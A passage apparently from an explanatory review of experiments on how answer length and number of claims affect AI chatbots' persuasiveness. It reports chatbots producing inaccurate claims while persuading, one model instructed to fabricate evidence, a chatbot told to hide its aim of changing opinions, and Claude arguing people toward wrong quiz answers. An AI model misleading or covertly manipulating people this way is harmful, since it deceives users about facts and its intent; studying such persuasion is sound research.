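Grok-3 made 13 more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5. If each claim added 0.30 points, Grok-3 should have been about 4 points more persuasive, but it was nearly 4 points less persuasive. Readers also felt they had learned less from it. They may have taken in less of what it wrote because there was too much, or its claims may have been less convincing. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that each model made about 16 accurate claims, so the number of accurate claims doesn't explain why GPT-4.5 was more persuasive. The models differ in many ways besides their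 claims, so a single comparison like this is weak evidence.

The table also shows how quickly the newer models of 2025 could produce claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly four per message, compared with an average of 0.7 across all the persuasive conversations. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so 28 claims would be one about every 20 seconds, and few readers could check them at that speed.

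### More claims, less accuracy

A second language model with access to web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But the information prompt, which persuaded best, made the chatbots' claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% with the other prompts to 62% with the information prompt. It fell from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3. For the older GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims, it fell by only about 5 percentage points.

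The information prompt may be part of the reason. It calls for facts that the user is unlikely to know, and a model probably gets obscure facts wrong more often than familiar ones. Readers are also least able to check obscure facts. A model that has to keep producing new evidence for one side may run out of good evidence and keep making claims anyway.

The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. By a rough calculation, they contained more than three times as many true claims as the average conversation and over seven times as many false ones.

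The false claims may not have done any of the persuading. To test this, the researchers compared all their conditions by the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one was associated with 0.30 points less. Adding a false claim was therefore associated with almost no gain. In one of the first experiment's two sets of conversations, inaccurate claims were associated with much less persuasion than accurate ones. In the other set, and in the second experiment, the estimates were too uncertain to show which kind of claim did better. False claims did not do significantly better than true ones in any of these comparisons.

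The researchers conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasive methods than a cause of their success. Stafford compares this to the philosophical definition of bullshit, which is speech without concern for whether it is true. He expects people to stop trusting models that keep doing this, which would limit how long the method works.

In a more direct test, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to invent evidence whenever a lie would persuade better than the truth. This did not significantly change its persuasiveness (0.73 points lower, p = .157). But its accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt. At about nine claims per conversation, that is one additional false claim in every four or five conversations, so the test was too weak to show whether fabricated evidence persuades people.

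### Detail and confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the amount of evidence in an answer more directly. They asked 304 American adults to judge factual claims and contested opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a single prewritten AI response. Low-detail responses had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic. High-detail responses had at least two of each. The researchers separately rewrote the responses in hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral and emphatic ("Undoubtedly") tones without changing their content.

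High detail moved beliefs 3.72 points further towards the AI's position and more than doubled the odds that a participant would change sides. These estimates are for the hedged responses, which served as the baseline, but the effect of detail didn't differ significantly between tones. The result is consistent with the view that length persuades by carrying more claims, and it comes from a setting where the researchers controlled the text and participants couldn't prolong the conversation.

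Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate claims from length. They made the detailed responses by adding facts, citations and statistics to the short ones, and didn't match or report the lengths. Readers who trusted longer answers would have produced the same result. The AI was also always right on the factual questions, so the experiment can't show whether detail would have made a wrong answer more convincing.

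The effect of tone is harder to explain if only claims persuade. Compared with a hedged response, a neutral one moved beliefs 5.84 points further and an emphatic one 3.42 points further, with the same facts in each. These differences are about as large as the effect of detail. Hedging can be informative, since an unsure source deserves less trust, but adding "undoubtedly" provides no evidence. Readers responded to how the AI presented its facts as well as to the facts themselves.

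### Weighing claims or counting them

A reader may see 25 statistics, check none of them, and conclude that the case must be strong. That reader is using the number of claims as a cue, much as another reader might use the number of words.

To test whether readers weigh claims, an experiment could hold the number of claims steady and vary their relevance, which readers can judge without looking anything up. This is a better test than checking whether false claims persuade, because someone can think hard about what a statistic implies and still have no way of knowing that the chatbot made it up. In the 2025 data, the closest thing to a relevance test is the contrast between the norms and mixed prompts, which suggests that readers do weigh claims to some extent. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so an experimenter would still need to swap relevant facts for irrelevant ones in otherwise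 identical text.

Durability might also help to distinguish persuasion by cues from persuasion by careful thought, because Petty and Cacioppo expect opinions based on cues to fade sooner. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect. That is more than a passing impression would leave, but not enough to show that they had been thoroughly convinced. A more useful test would compare how well the effect lasts after conversations with many claims and after conversations with few.

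Readers who weigh every claim can still be misled if they forget who chose the claims. The example of the three cities assumes that the reader came across them by chance. Suppose instead that 100 cities have tried a congestion charge and traffic fell in 50 of them. A chatbot arguing for the charge can describe 20 successes, and one arguing against it can describe 20 failures. Every fact in either list is true and relevant, but the list is weak evidence about whether charges work, because the chatbot would have found 20 examples whether they work or not. A language model can compile such a list for almost any position in seconds.

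In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the same information prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, and had it argue with 1,500 British adults on 60 of the positions from the 2025 study, chosen because people had been persuadable on them. Agreement rose by 12.6 points over conversations of two to six rounds. It rose by only 6.3 points in a group who first read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion with facts and evidence and to hide that it was doing so. Telling participants only that they were talking to an AI, which nearly all of them already knew, made no meaningful difference.

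Participants who knew the chatbot's purpose were half as persuaded as those who didn't, although both groups received the same kind of case. The chatbot didn't know what participants had read, and those who knew its purpose didn't cut their conversations short. They also argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative. Some may have resisted on principle, since people dislike being tricked and the notice revealed that the chatbot was hiding its purpose. But a careful reader should also discount evidence from a source that presents only one side. If that explains even part of the drop, participants who didn't know the purpose gave the chatbot's facts more weight than a one-sided selection deserves.

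## The view that extra length adds little or backfires

Sceptics expect extra length to add little persuasion and sometimes to reduce it, whereas both of the previous views expect a longer answer to persuade better, at least if the extra text contains relevant claims. The sceptics' best argument is that most writers begin with their strongest points, so whatever they add later tends to be weaker. A chatbot that gives its two best reasons for a congestion charge in 60 words has to add weaker ones to fill 300. The reader then has more to read and weaker reasons on average, and may start to suspect that the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

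### Looking like an expert and a salesperson

*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) found that people who give many arguments seem more expert but also more eager to persuade. Readers are more likely to agree with someone who seems expert but less likely to agree with someone who seems eager to persuade, so the extra arguments had little or no overall benefit.

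The newsletter writer Rinaldo, in *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, cites five experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one, 475 people read an email from a fictional community member supporting an upcoming ballot measure, with either one argument or nine. The sender seemed more expert and more intent on persuading to those who read nine arguments, but their attitudes to the measure ended up about the same as those of people who read one.

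Statisticians call this pattern suppression. If extra arguments raise agreement by 4 points by making the source seem expert and lower it by 4 by making the source seem pushy, their total effect is zero. Changing how much readers care about either impression should then make the number of arguments matter. When Bergman and colleagues told participants to listen to experts, the message with nine arguments worked better, and when they told participants to be wary of people with an agenda, the shorter message did.

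*15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes three experiments from an earlier stage of the same project. They measured whether the source seemed biased rather than whether it seemed intent on persuading. In the first, 369 people saw an Instagram post that recommended a cold-brew coffee and gave three or nine reasons. The researchers drew the reasons at random from a list of ten, so those in the longer posts weren't systematically weaker. Nine reasons produced slightly better attitudes to the coffee but no more interest in trying it. In the second experiment, 374 people read one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer, and the number of reviews made no difference to their attitudes or interest.

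The third experiment, with 969 people, tested every number of reviews from one to ten. A second review was enough to make the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, with no net effect on attitudes. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they found 3.3 reviews suspicious. Catapano suggests that suspicion begins when someone argues more than is usual for the setting. If so, the restaurant results are a poor guide to chatbots, because most users expect a chatbot to write at length.

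The evidence that the two impressions caused the cancellation is also weaker than the evidence that more arguments produced both impressions. The researchers chose how many arguments people saw, but not how biased the source seemed to them. In the coffee experiment, participants rated the coffee before the person recommending it, so disliking the coffee may have led them to judge that person more harshly. The later experiment with instructions about experts and agendas is more convincing because the researchers changed what readers valued.

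### Adding and averaging

Extra arguments can also fail without making anyone suspicious. Suppose a reader rates two arguments 9 and 8 out of 10 for strength, and the writer adds a third that the reader rates 4. The third argument raises the total from 17 to 21 but lowers the average from 8.5 to 7, so the case will seem stronger to a reader who adds the ratings and weaker to one who averages them.

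Under simple averaging, a third argument rated 8 would also weaken the case slightly, which is implausible. The problem goes away if the average includes the reader's starting opinion. The last row of this table assumes a starting opinion of 5.

| How the reader combines arguments | Two arguments (9 and 8) | With a third rated 4 | With a third rated 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 17 | 21 | 25 |
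| Averaging | 8.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Averaging, with a starting opinion of 5 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

In the last row, a good third argument helps a little and a poor one does harm. Further good arguments would help less and less, because the reader's opinion can't rise above the strength of the arguments.

*"Top 10" Reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) tested averaging on real public information campaigns. People saw either an original list of ten reasons or a shortened version with only the strongest reasons. The outcomes below are on scales from 1 to 7.

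| Campaign | People | Outcome | Strongest reasons only | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.36 (two reasons) | 3.90 |
| Voting | 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.25 (three reasons) | 5.54 |
| Applying to the University of Michigan | 223 adults | How convincing the advertisement was | 4.48 (one reason) | 4.01 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The writers of such lists seem to expect the opposite effect. When Weaver and colleagues asked 34 other people which smoking campaign would persuade more smokers, 88% chose the one with ten reasons.

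In another experiment on exercise, the shorter list worked better only for people who enjoy thinking hard. People who don't enjoy it leaned slightly towards the longer list, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the theory that careless readers take length as a sign of strength, but the analysis covered only 54 people.

The weaker reasons in these lists were true and relevant, such as that quitting smoking makes clothes smell better. Earlier experiments, including those in which Petty and Cacioppo gave involved students extra weak arguments, had used arguments so poor that readers might have begun to distrust the source. Weaver and colleagues distinguish averaging from the "dilution effect", in which irrelevant information weakens a judgement. For example, people might expect lower marks from a student who studies 30 hours a week after learning the student's favourite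 colour. For chatbots, averaging would apply to extra claims that are weaker than the first ones, and dilution to padding.

Averaging doesn't fully explain the smoking result. When a larger group rated the reasons one at a time, the two strongest averaged 6.6 for seriousness and the other eight averaged 5.8, so under averaging the full list should have scored about 6.0. But the smokers who read all ten rated the severity of smoking's consequences at 4.8, lower than the weaker reasons scored individually. With so few smokers, part of the drop may be due to chance. A long list of reasons to quit may also have annoyed them.

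In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) found that adding weaker arguments raised support in one experiment and lowered it in another. In the first, 153 people read a post by a fictional politician who wanted to renovate a cultural centre. Support averaged 3.88 out of 5 when he gave only a strong argument about energy use, and 4.22 when he added three weaker ones about windows, lighting and terrace tiles. In the second, about a railway line, adding three weak arguments lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47.

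Obermaier and Koch noticed that readers of the first post rated its weak arguments only 0.78 points below the strong one, compared with a gap of 1.31 points in the railway experiment. In a later experiment on health check-ups, they varied the strength of the added arguments directly. Moderately strong additions increased persuasion and weak ones reduced it (last row of the ratings table above). The drop in the railway experiment is somewhat uncertain by itself, since a two-sided test on the published averages gives a p-value of about .08.

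These results are partly consistent with the view that claims persuade. On both accounts, relevant, convincing additions should help. The accounts differ on poor additions, which should help a little if readers count claims, make no difference if readers ignore the poor ones, and reduce persuasion if readers average the quality of the claims.

### Longer answers from chatbots

Three studies from 2026 provide evidence about AI answers, although none of them varied length independently of everything else.

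Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge whether GPT-5 had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact but changed the final conclusion to a wrong one. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. A statistical model gave these estimates of how often participants judged an answer correctly:

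| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |

Participants caught medium-length wrong answers about twice as often as short ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest there may be a "sweet spot", where an answer has enough structure to follow but not so much that it overwhelms the reader.

However, they didn't randomise length. Each question had only one answer, at one length, so the medium answers may have belonged to questions where the error was easier to see. The seven wrong answers were split across three lengths, leaving only two or three questions for each, and recruiting more participants wouldn't fix that. The 95% intervals for wrong answers also overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. The result is a reason to run a proper experiment on mid-length answers, but it isn't much evidence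 that they work better.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes closer to a test of padding. The researchers asked 407 British adults to decide whether a fictional city should approve the risk budget that experts recommended for a flood barrier. Participants then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant drew on the same prewritten arguments in every conversation. For a random half of participants, it also explained them with references and analogies to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which lengthened its answers from about 98 words to 119. The researchers separately randomised whether the assistant was neutral or warm. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, but its answers were no longer than the neutral version's.

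The table shows how far participants' confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tone | No personal references (about 98 words) | Personal references (about 119 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 8.2 points |

With a neutral tone, the longer, personalised answers were significantly less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest dilution as one possible reason, since the analogies gave no information about the budget. But with a warm tone, the same 21 extra words accompanied a larger fall in confidence, though the difference wasn't significant. Length alone can't explain these results, because the direction of the difference changed with the assistant's tone.

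Answer length also didn't predict persuasion when the researchers added it to their statistical model, or when they compared participants who had the same kind of assistant. They randomised personalisation, not length, so the model can't separate the effects of the two. The comparisons within each group avoid that problem, but answer lengths there barely varied (standard deviations of 5 to 9 words), so only a very large effect of length would have shown up. The experiment therefore shows that 21 words of personal framing don't reliably help a chatbot persuade, but it provides little evidence about the difference between 100 words and 400.

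Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, studied much longer answers. They analysed logs from an undergraduate AI course whose students could get help from a GPT-4o mini tutor. Using a language model to label the messages, they found 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a student was still confused about an earlier answer and later sent another message. The tutor's replies to these confused students averaged 442 words.

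Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student's next message would show understanding (95% interval 11% to 28%). That would lower a 12% chance of understanding to about 10%. The odds of further confusion were 10% higher. Among the shortest quarter of replies, 16.2% led to understanding, compared with 6.1% among the longest quarter. After adjusting for length, replies with an analogy, comparison or example had about twice the odds of leading to understanding, but only 90 replies contained one.

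The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the link with length. But nobody randomised the length of the replies, and a student with a harder problem would probably get a longer reply and also stay confused for longer. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that shorter replies would have helped. Their measure of understanding is also loose, because it includes both students who said "got it" and students who moved to a new topic without showing confusion, some of whom may have given up.

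### Suspicion, comprehension and sample size

Defenders of the other two views can reply that people may be less suspicious when the writer is a machine. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Zakary Tormala, who also worked on the experiments with many arguments, says people tend to believe AI isn't trying to persuade them. He and two colleagues found that people were more open to opposing political views when they thought the message came from AI. If a long answer makes a chatbot seem expert but not pushy, suspicion no longer cancels out the benefit of seeming expert, and length should help it persuade.

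The idea that suspicion limits the persuasiveness of long answers would also fit Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a chatbot was half as persuasive when readers knew it had instructions to change their opinion. An experimenter could test the idea by varying the number of arguments and whether readers are told about the instructions. If the idea is right, telling readers should reduce the persuasive effect of an answer with nine arguments more than that of an answer with one.

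A second reply is that understanding an answer and being persuaded by it are different outcomes. A confused student may still believe the tutor, just as longer explanations in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues raised readers' confidence but not their ability to spot mistakes. The results from Friedman and colleagues are more useful here if we look at how often participants accepted an answer, whether or not it was right. Participants accepted 72% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones when the answers were short, compared with 80% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones when they were long. Acceptance rose with length for right answers and fell for wrong ones, which gives no clear support to either side.

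Extra arguments from human writers do not always fail either. They helped persuade the involved students in Chaiken's experiment, and minor improvements increased support for the cultural centre.

The experiments that found no net effect may also have been too small to detect one. With 475 people in two equal groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 6 points. Even the information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 was only 2.29 points more persuasive than their basic prompt. A benefit of that size from extra arguments could go undetected in the ballot experiment.

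The AI studies are also limited by the lengths they cover. The longer answers in the flood-barrier experiment averaged 119 words, and the longest in the critical-thinking study had 150, whereas chatbots debating British policy averaged 294 words per message. Only the tutoring logs contain answers that long, and they don't record whether anyone changed their mind.

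## What happened when AI persuaders were made to write less

Forcing a chatbot to write less should show whether and why length makes it persuasive. If readers take length as a sign of quality, any large cut should make the chatbot less persuasive. If they respond to claims, a cut should hurt only when it removes claims. If extra length adds little, a cut should have almost no effect. Two papers from 2026 report such cuts, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, the chatbot lost its whole lead over human experts, while in the other the researchers detected no loss of persuasiveness.

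### Short, slow replies

For their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours each on research, and earned bonuses for changing people's minds. The chatbots, which were told to persuade with information, were still 6.0 points more persuasive.

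The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their gain in persuasion was small and uncertain (1.0 point, 95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

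The researchers also slowed a version of the AI to the debaters' pace. They aimed for an average of 51 words per message and held back each reply for about 92 seconds, where the ordinary AI answered in under a second. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

next target = (51 − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

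If a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its next target would be 42. The final average was 55 words, compared with 294 for the unconstrained AI.

The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0, −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers assigned participants at random, so the constraint must have caused the loss. The unconstrained AI's persuasive effect averaged 13.9 points across the two studies, so the constrained AI still kept about 70% of that effect while using less than a fifth as many words per message.

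It's also unclear how much of the loss came from the shorter messages, because the researchers didn't vary length and delay separately. Each reply took 92 seconds, so participants spent nearly ten minutes of the average conversation waiting. Their attention may have drifted, or they may have used the time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to argue back. The delay didn't make people quit early, since conversations with the two versions had about the same number of exchanges (6.4 and 6.5).

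### Whether claims account for the AI's lead

The length limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this drop explains the loss in persuasiveness, and they offer several kinds of evidence.

Participants rated their conversation partner on seven scales from 0 to 100. The length constraint lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. It lowered enjoyment and the feeling of being understood by only 6 or 7 points. This pattern fits the explanation that longer answers persuade by giving more information, but it doesn't exclude the possibility that people treat length itself as a sign of quality. Someone who assumes a long answer is well supported would also rate its arguments as strong and feel well informed by it.

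The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, covering the different human persuaders and AI models. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and the researchers suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not they are true. In the third of the 2025 experiments, by contrast, a false claim had added almost nothing to the persuasive effect. Participants in the later experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Readers could produce this result by weighing every claim without being able to check any, or by only counting claims.

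The researchers also predicted each participant's final opinion from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. They used the logarithm of the number of claims, which assumes that each doubling has the same effect, so going from 5 claims to 10 matters as much as going from 20 to 40. Before accounting for claims, the AI led the groups of laypeople and debaters by about 4 to 8 points. At equal numbers of claims, its lead shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 3.0).

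That calculation left out the constrained AI. When the researchers included it, the estimate changed sign, putting humans 1.4 points ahead at equal numbers of claims (−0.1 to 3.0). The comparison below probably shows why. Its words per conversation are rough estimates, found by multiplying average message length by the average number of exchanges, and the debaters' claim count is calculated from the reported 54% rise.

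| Persuader | Words per message | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Persuasive effect relative to unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | 1,900 | 37 | 1.9 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 350 | 12 | 3.4 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 280 | 4.6 | 1.6 | −4.1 points |

The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters in messages of about the same length, but was no more persuasive. If each halving of the number of claims reduces persuasion by the same amount, the first two rows imply a reduction of about 2.6 points per halving. The debaters should then have been 3 or 4 points less persuasive than the constrained AI.

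If length works as a cue, we would expect this tie, since the messages looked about equally long. But the debaters may also have chosen better claims or adapted them better to the person. The constrained AI may have packed its claims too closely together, at about one every 30 words, with no room to explain why each one mattered. In that case, the unconstrained AI's extra words were useful even where they contained no claims.

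Claims also had a stronger association with persuasion than words did when Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of each into the same statistical model. A computer can count words exactly, but counting claims takes judgement and introduces errors. Such errors usually make an association look weaker, yet the association for claims was still stronger. However, the number of claims was not randomised, and persuaders who make more claims may also know the subject better.

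In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions formed from cues fade sooner, so if the AI had mostly impressed people with the length of its answers, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. However, the human figure is too close to zero for an exact comparison, and an effect that shrinks by 86% is not strong evidence of deep conviction.

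### Half the words, two-thirds of the claims

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) shortened responses less and added no delay. Its participants were American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the US government faked the moon landings. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 condensed this into one statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, averaging 82. GPT-4 then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation, and they rated the statement again.

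In the Baseline condition, GPT-4 was instructed to persuade participants by responding to their reasoning. The Concise condition added an instruction to keep replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive". The No Facts condition banned counterevidence, alternative explanations and reasoned argument, but GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. In the Just-the-Facts condition, GPT-4 presented the evidence without trying to persuade.

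| Condition | People | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Fall in belief, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Concise | 137 | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| No Facts | 129 | 829 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Just-the-Facts | 127 | 1,340 | 33.2 | 2.5 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |

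This experiment had no control group, so these figures show only how far belief fell within each group. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group, which chatted about an unrelated subject, so part of the small fall under No Facts may not have come from persuasion.

Halving the text did not detectably weaken the effect. The estimated effect was 2.7 points larger for Concise than for Baseline, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. Costello and colleagues warn that their groups were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. But the result is more informative than that warning suggests, because the estimate favoured Concise and the interval excludes a loss of 3 points. Concise would have lost about that much if its effect had been 30% smaller than Baseline's, the reduction seen with the constrained AI in the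 policy debates.

The No Facts chatbot reduced belief by 7.2 points less than Baseline (2.8 to 11.4), despite using 41% more words than Concise. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as comparing accounts of the Kennedy assassination to a game of telephone or asking participants to think of the families bereaved on 9/11. If length alone persuaded people, these conversations should have worked better than the concise ones. They don't show what happens when a chatbot makes fewer claims but still argues properly, because the prompt banned all arguments. Length might also work as a cue only when there is some argument, just as a thick report impresses only people who assume it contains evidence.

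The researchers had another model rate the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasive techniques to see what the concise replies had dropped. Compared with Baseline, Concise scored only slightly lower on factual rebuttal (0.35 standard deviations) but much lower on building rapport (1.12). It made a third fewer claims, but the mix of claims was similar, with specific, checkable facts making up 45% of them, compared with 48% in Baseline. So GPT-4 had cut pleasantries more than evidence. This did not make it detectably less persuasive, as one would expect if padding doesn't persuade.

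Extra claims didn't seem to help much either. Just-the-Facts conversations had seven more claims than Baseline ones and reduced belief by about the same amount. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional specific factual claim was associated with a change of −0.003 points in the reduction of belief (−0.10 to 0.09). *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* estimated 0.30 points per claim, well above even the upper end of that interval. The per-claim comparison wasn't randomised, though, and stubborn believers may have drawn more claims out of the AI, which would hide a benefit.

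The type of claim mattered more. Belief fell further when a larger share of the claims spelled out what would have to be true if the theory were correct, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for 50 years. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by an additional 1.5 points on average (0.4 to 2.6). Costello and colleagues think the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

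In their second experiment, GPT-5.2 either talked with participants for three rounds, making about 43 claims, or wrote them a single tailored message with about 19. The conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and the message by 11.8. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the message's effect was an estimated 79% of the conversation's, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Readers of the message also couldn't reply, so the modest difference may not be due to the message having fewer claims.

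### How both results can be right

The two teams shortened replies by different amounts. Concise replies averaged 196 words, which is short for GPT-4 but more than three times the constrained AI's 55. The Concise replies kept 68% of the Baseline claims, while the constrained AI kept 32% of the unconstrained AI's. A chatbot may be able to cut its replies from 200 words to 100 without losing much persuasiveness, but lose more if it cuts them much further.

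Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. The policy debates imply a loss of 2.6 points per halving of claims, so the cut from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should produce a loss of about 1.5 points. That is at the edge of the interval for Concise, so the results are in some tension but don't clearly conflict. The rate is only a rough guide, because the two teams extracted claims with different methods and measured beliefs about different things. Calculating it also requires assuming that the reduction in claims caused the whole 4.2-point loss. If the 92-second wait caused part of that loss, the loss per halving is less than 2.6 points, and the two results are easier to reconcile.

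The effect of length may also depend on the topic. If someone believes the moon landings were faked because the flag seemed to wave, a chatbot can answer by explaining that a rod along the top held the flag out. Further facts about the flag add little. Raising fuel duty affects prices, pollution, rural drivers and public revenue, so a longer answer about it may be more useful because each claim can cover a different effect. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the same cut in length on both kinds of topic.

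The results count most against the idea that length alone is enough to persuade, because the 829 words without evidence did so little. Sceptics seem to be right about the increase from 588 to 1,226 words in the conspiracy conversations. But in the policy debates, 294-word messages persuaded better than 55-word ones, so long answers don't generally backfire, unless the delay accounts for the entire difference.

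### Word counts and emphatic certainty in a quiz

Researchers sometimes estimate the role of length statistically instead of cutting the AI's text. Liu, Salvi and colleagues did this with data from a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

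Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, while the humans wrote 14.

Claude was about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question, but it lost about one point with each further question while they stayed level. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude's advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way had no such effect. Long answers may have impressed people at first and then less so with experience, but people may equally have tired of Claude's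 repetitive style or stopped trusting it altogether.

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for the source of Claude's advantage. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and it needs two estimates:

- a: how much the treatment changes the mediator
- b: how much the outcome changes with the mediator, among people who received the same treatment

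The product a × b is the indirect effect, and the rest of the total effect is the direct effect. Claude wrote 622 more words of persuasion over the whole quiz (a), and each extra word was associated with 0.011 points more compliance (b). Multiplying the unrounded values gives an indirect effect of 6.5 points, which is most of Claude's lead. The evidence for this effect was borderline, with p = .037 by one test and an interval of −0.02 to 12.20 by another.

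The researchers then analysed word count together with four other features: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", maximizers such as "completely", and positive or negative tone. Only maximizers still had a significant indirect effect, of 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7). They conclude that Claude's advantage may be related to its extremely confident language, and that length alone isn't enough.

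The second conclusion is stronger than the estimates support. The estimate for word count fell only from 6.5 points to 4.8, which is still more than three times the estimate for maximizers. It lost statistical significance because it was imprecise, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude almost always wrote far more than the humans did, so the data contain few cases that could separate the effect of more words from that of talking to Claude.

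Other results also make it hard to explain AI persuasion by confident wording alone. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 wrote 51 words per chat and used maximizers more often than Claude. Overall, it still wasn't significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first study (62.6% versus 59.3%). In the policy debates, the AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than the humans, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead. Sounding certain may have helped in a quiz with right and wrong answers, but it can't explain why chatbots beat the human debaters.

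### Why mediation analysis is weaker than randomising length

Liu and colleagues assigned persuaders at random, so we can conclude from the first estimate (a) that Claude caused people to read more words. But they didn't assign word counts at random, so the second estimate (b) is only a correlation. If a sceptical quiz taker keeps objecting and Claude keeps answering, the chat grows long and the quiz taker still refuses, which makes length look less persuasive than it is. An interested quiz taker who was inclined to agree anyway may also prolong the chat, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. Adjusting for measured differences between quiz takers doesn't remove the bias from unmeasured ones.

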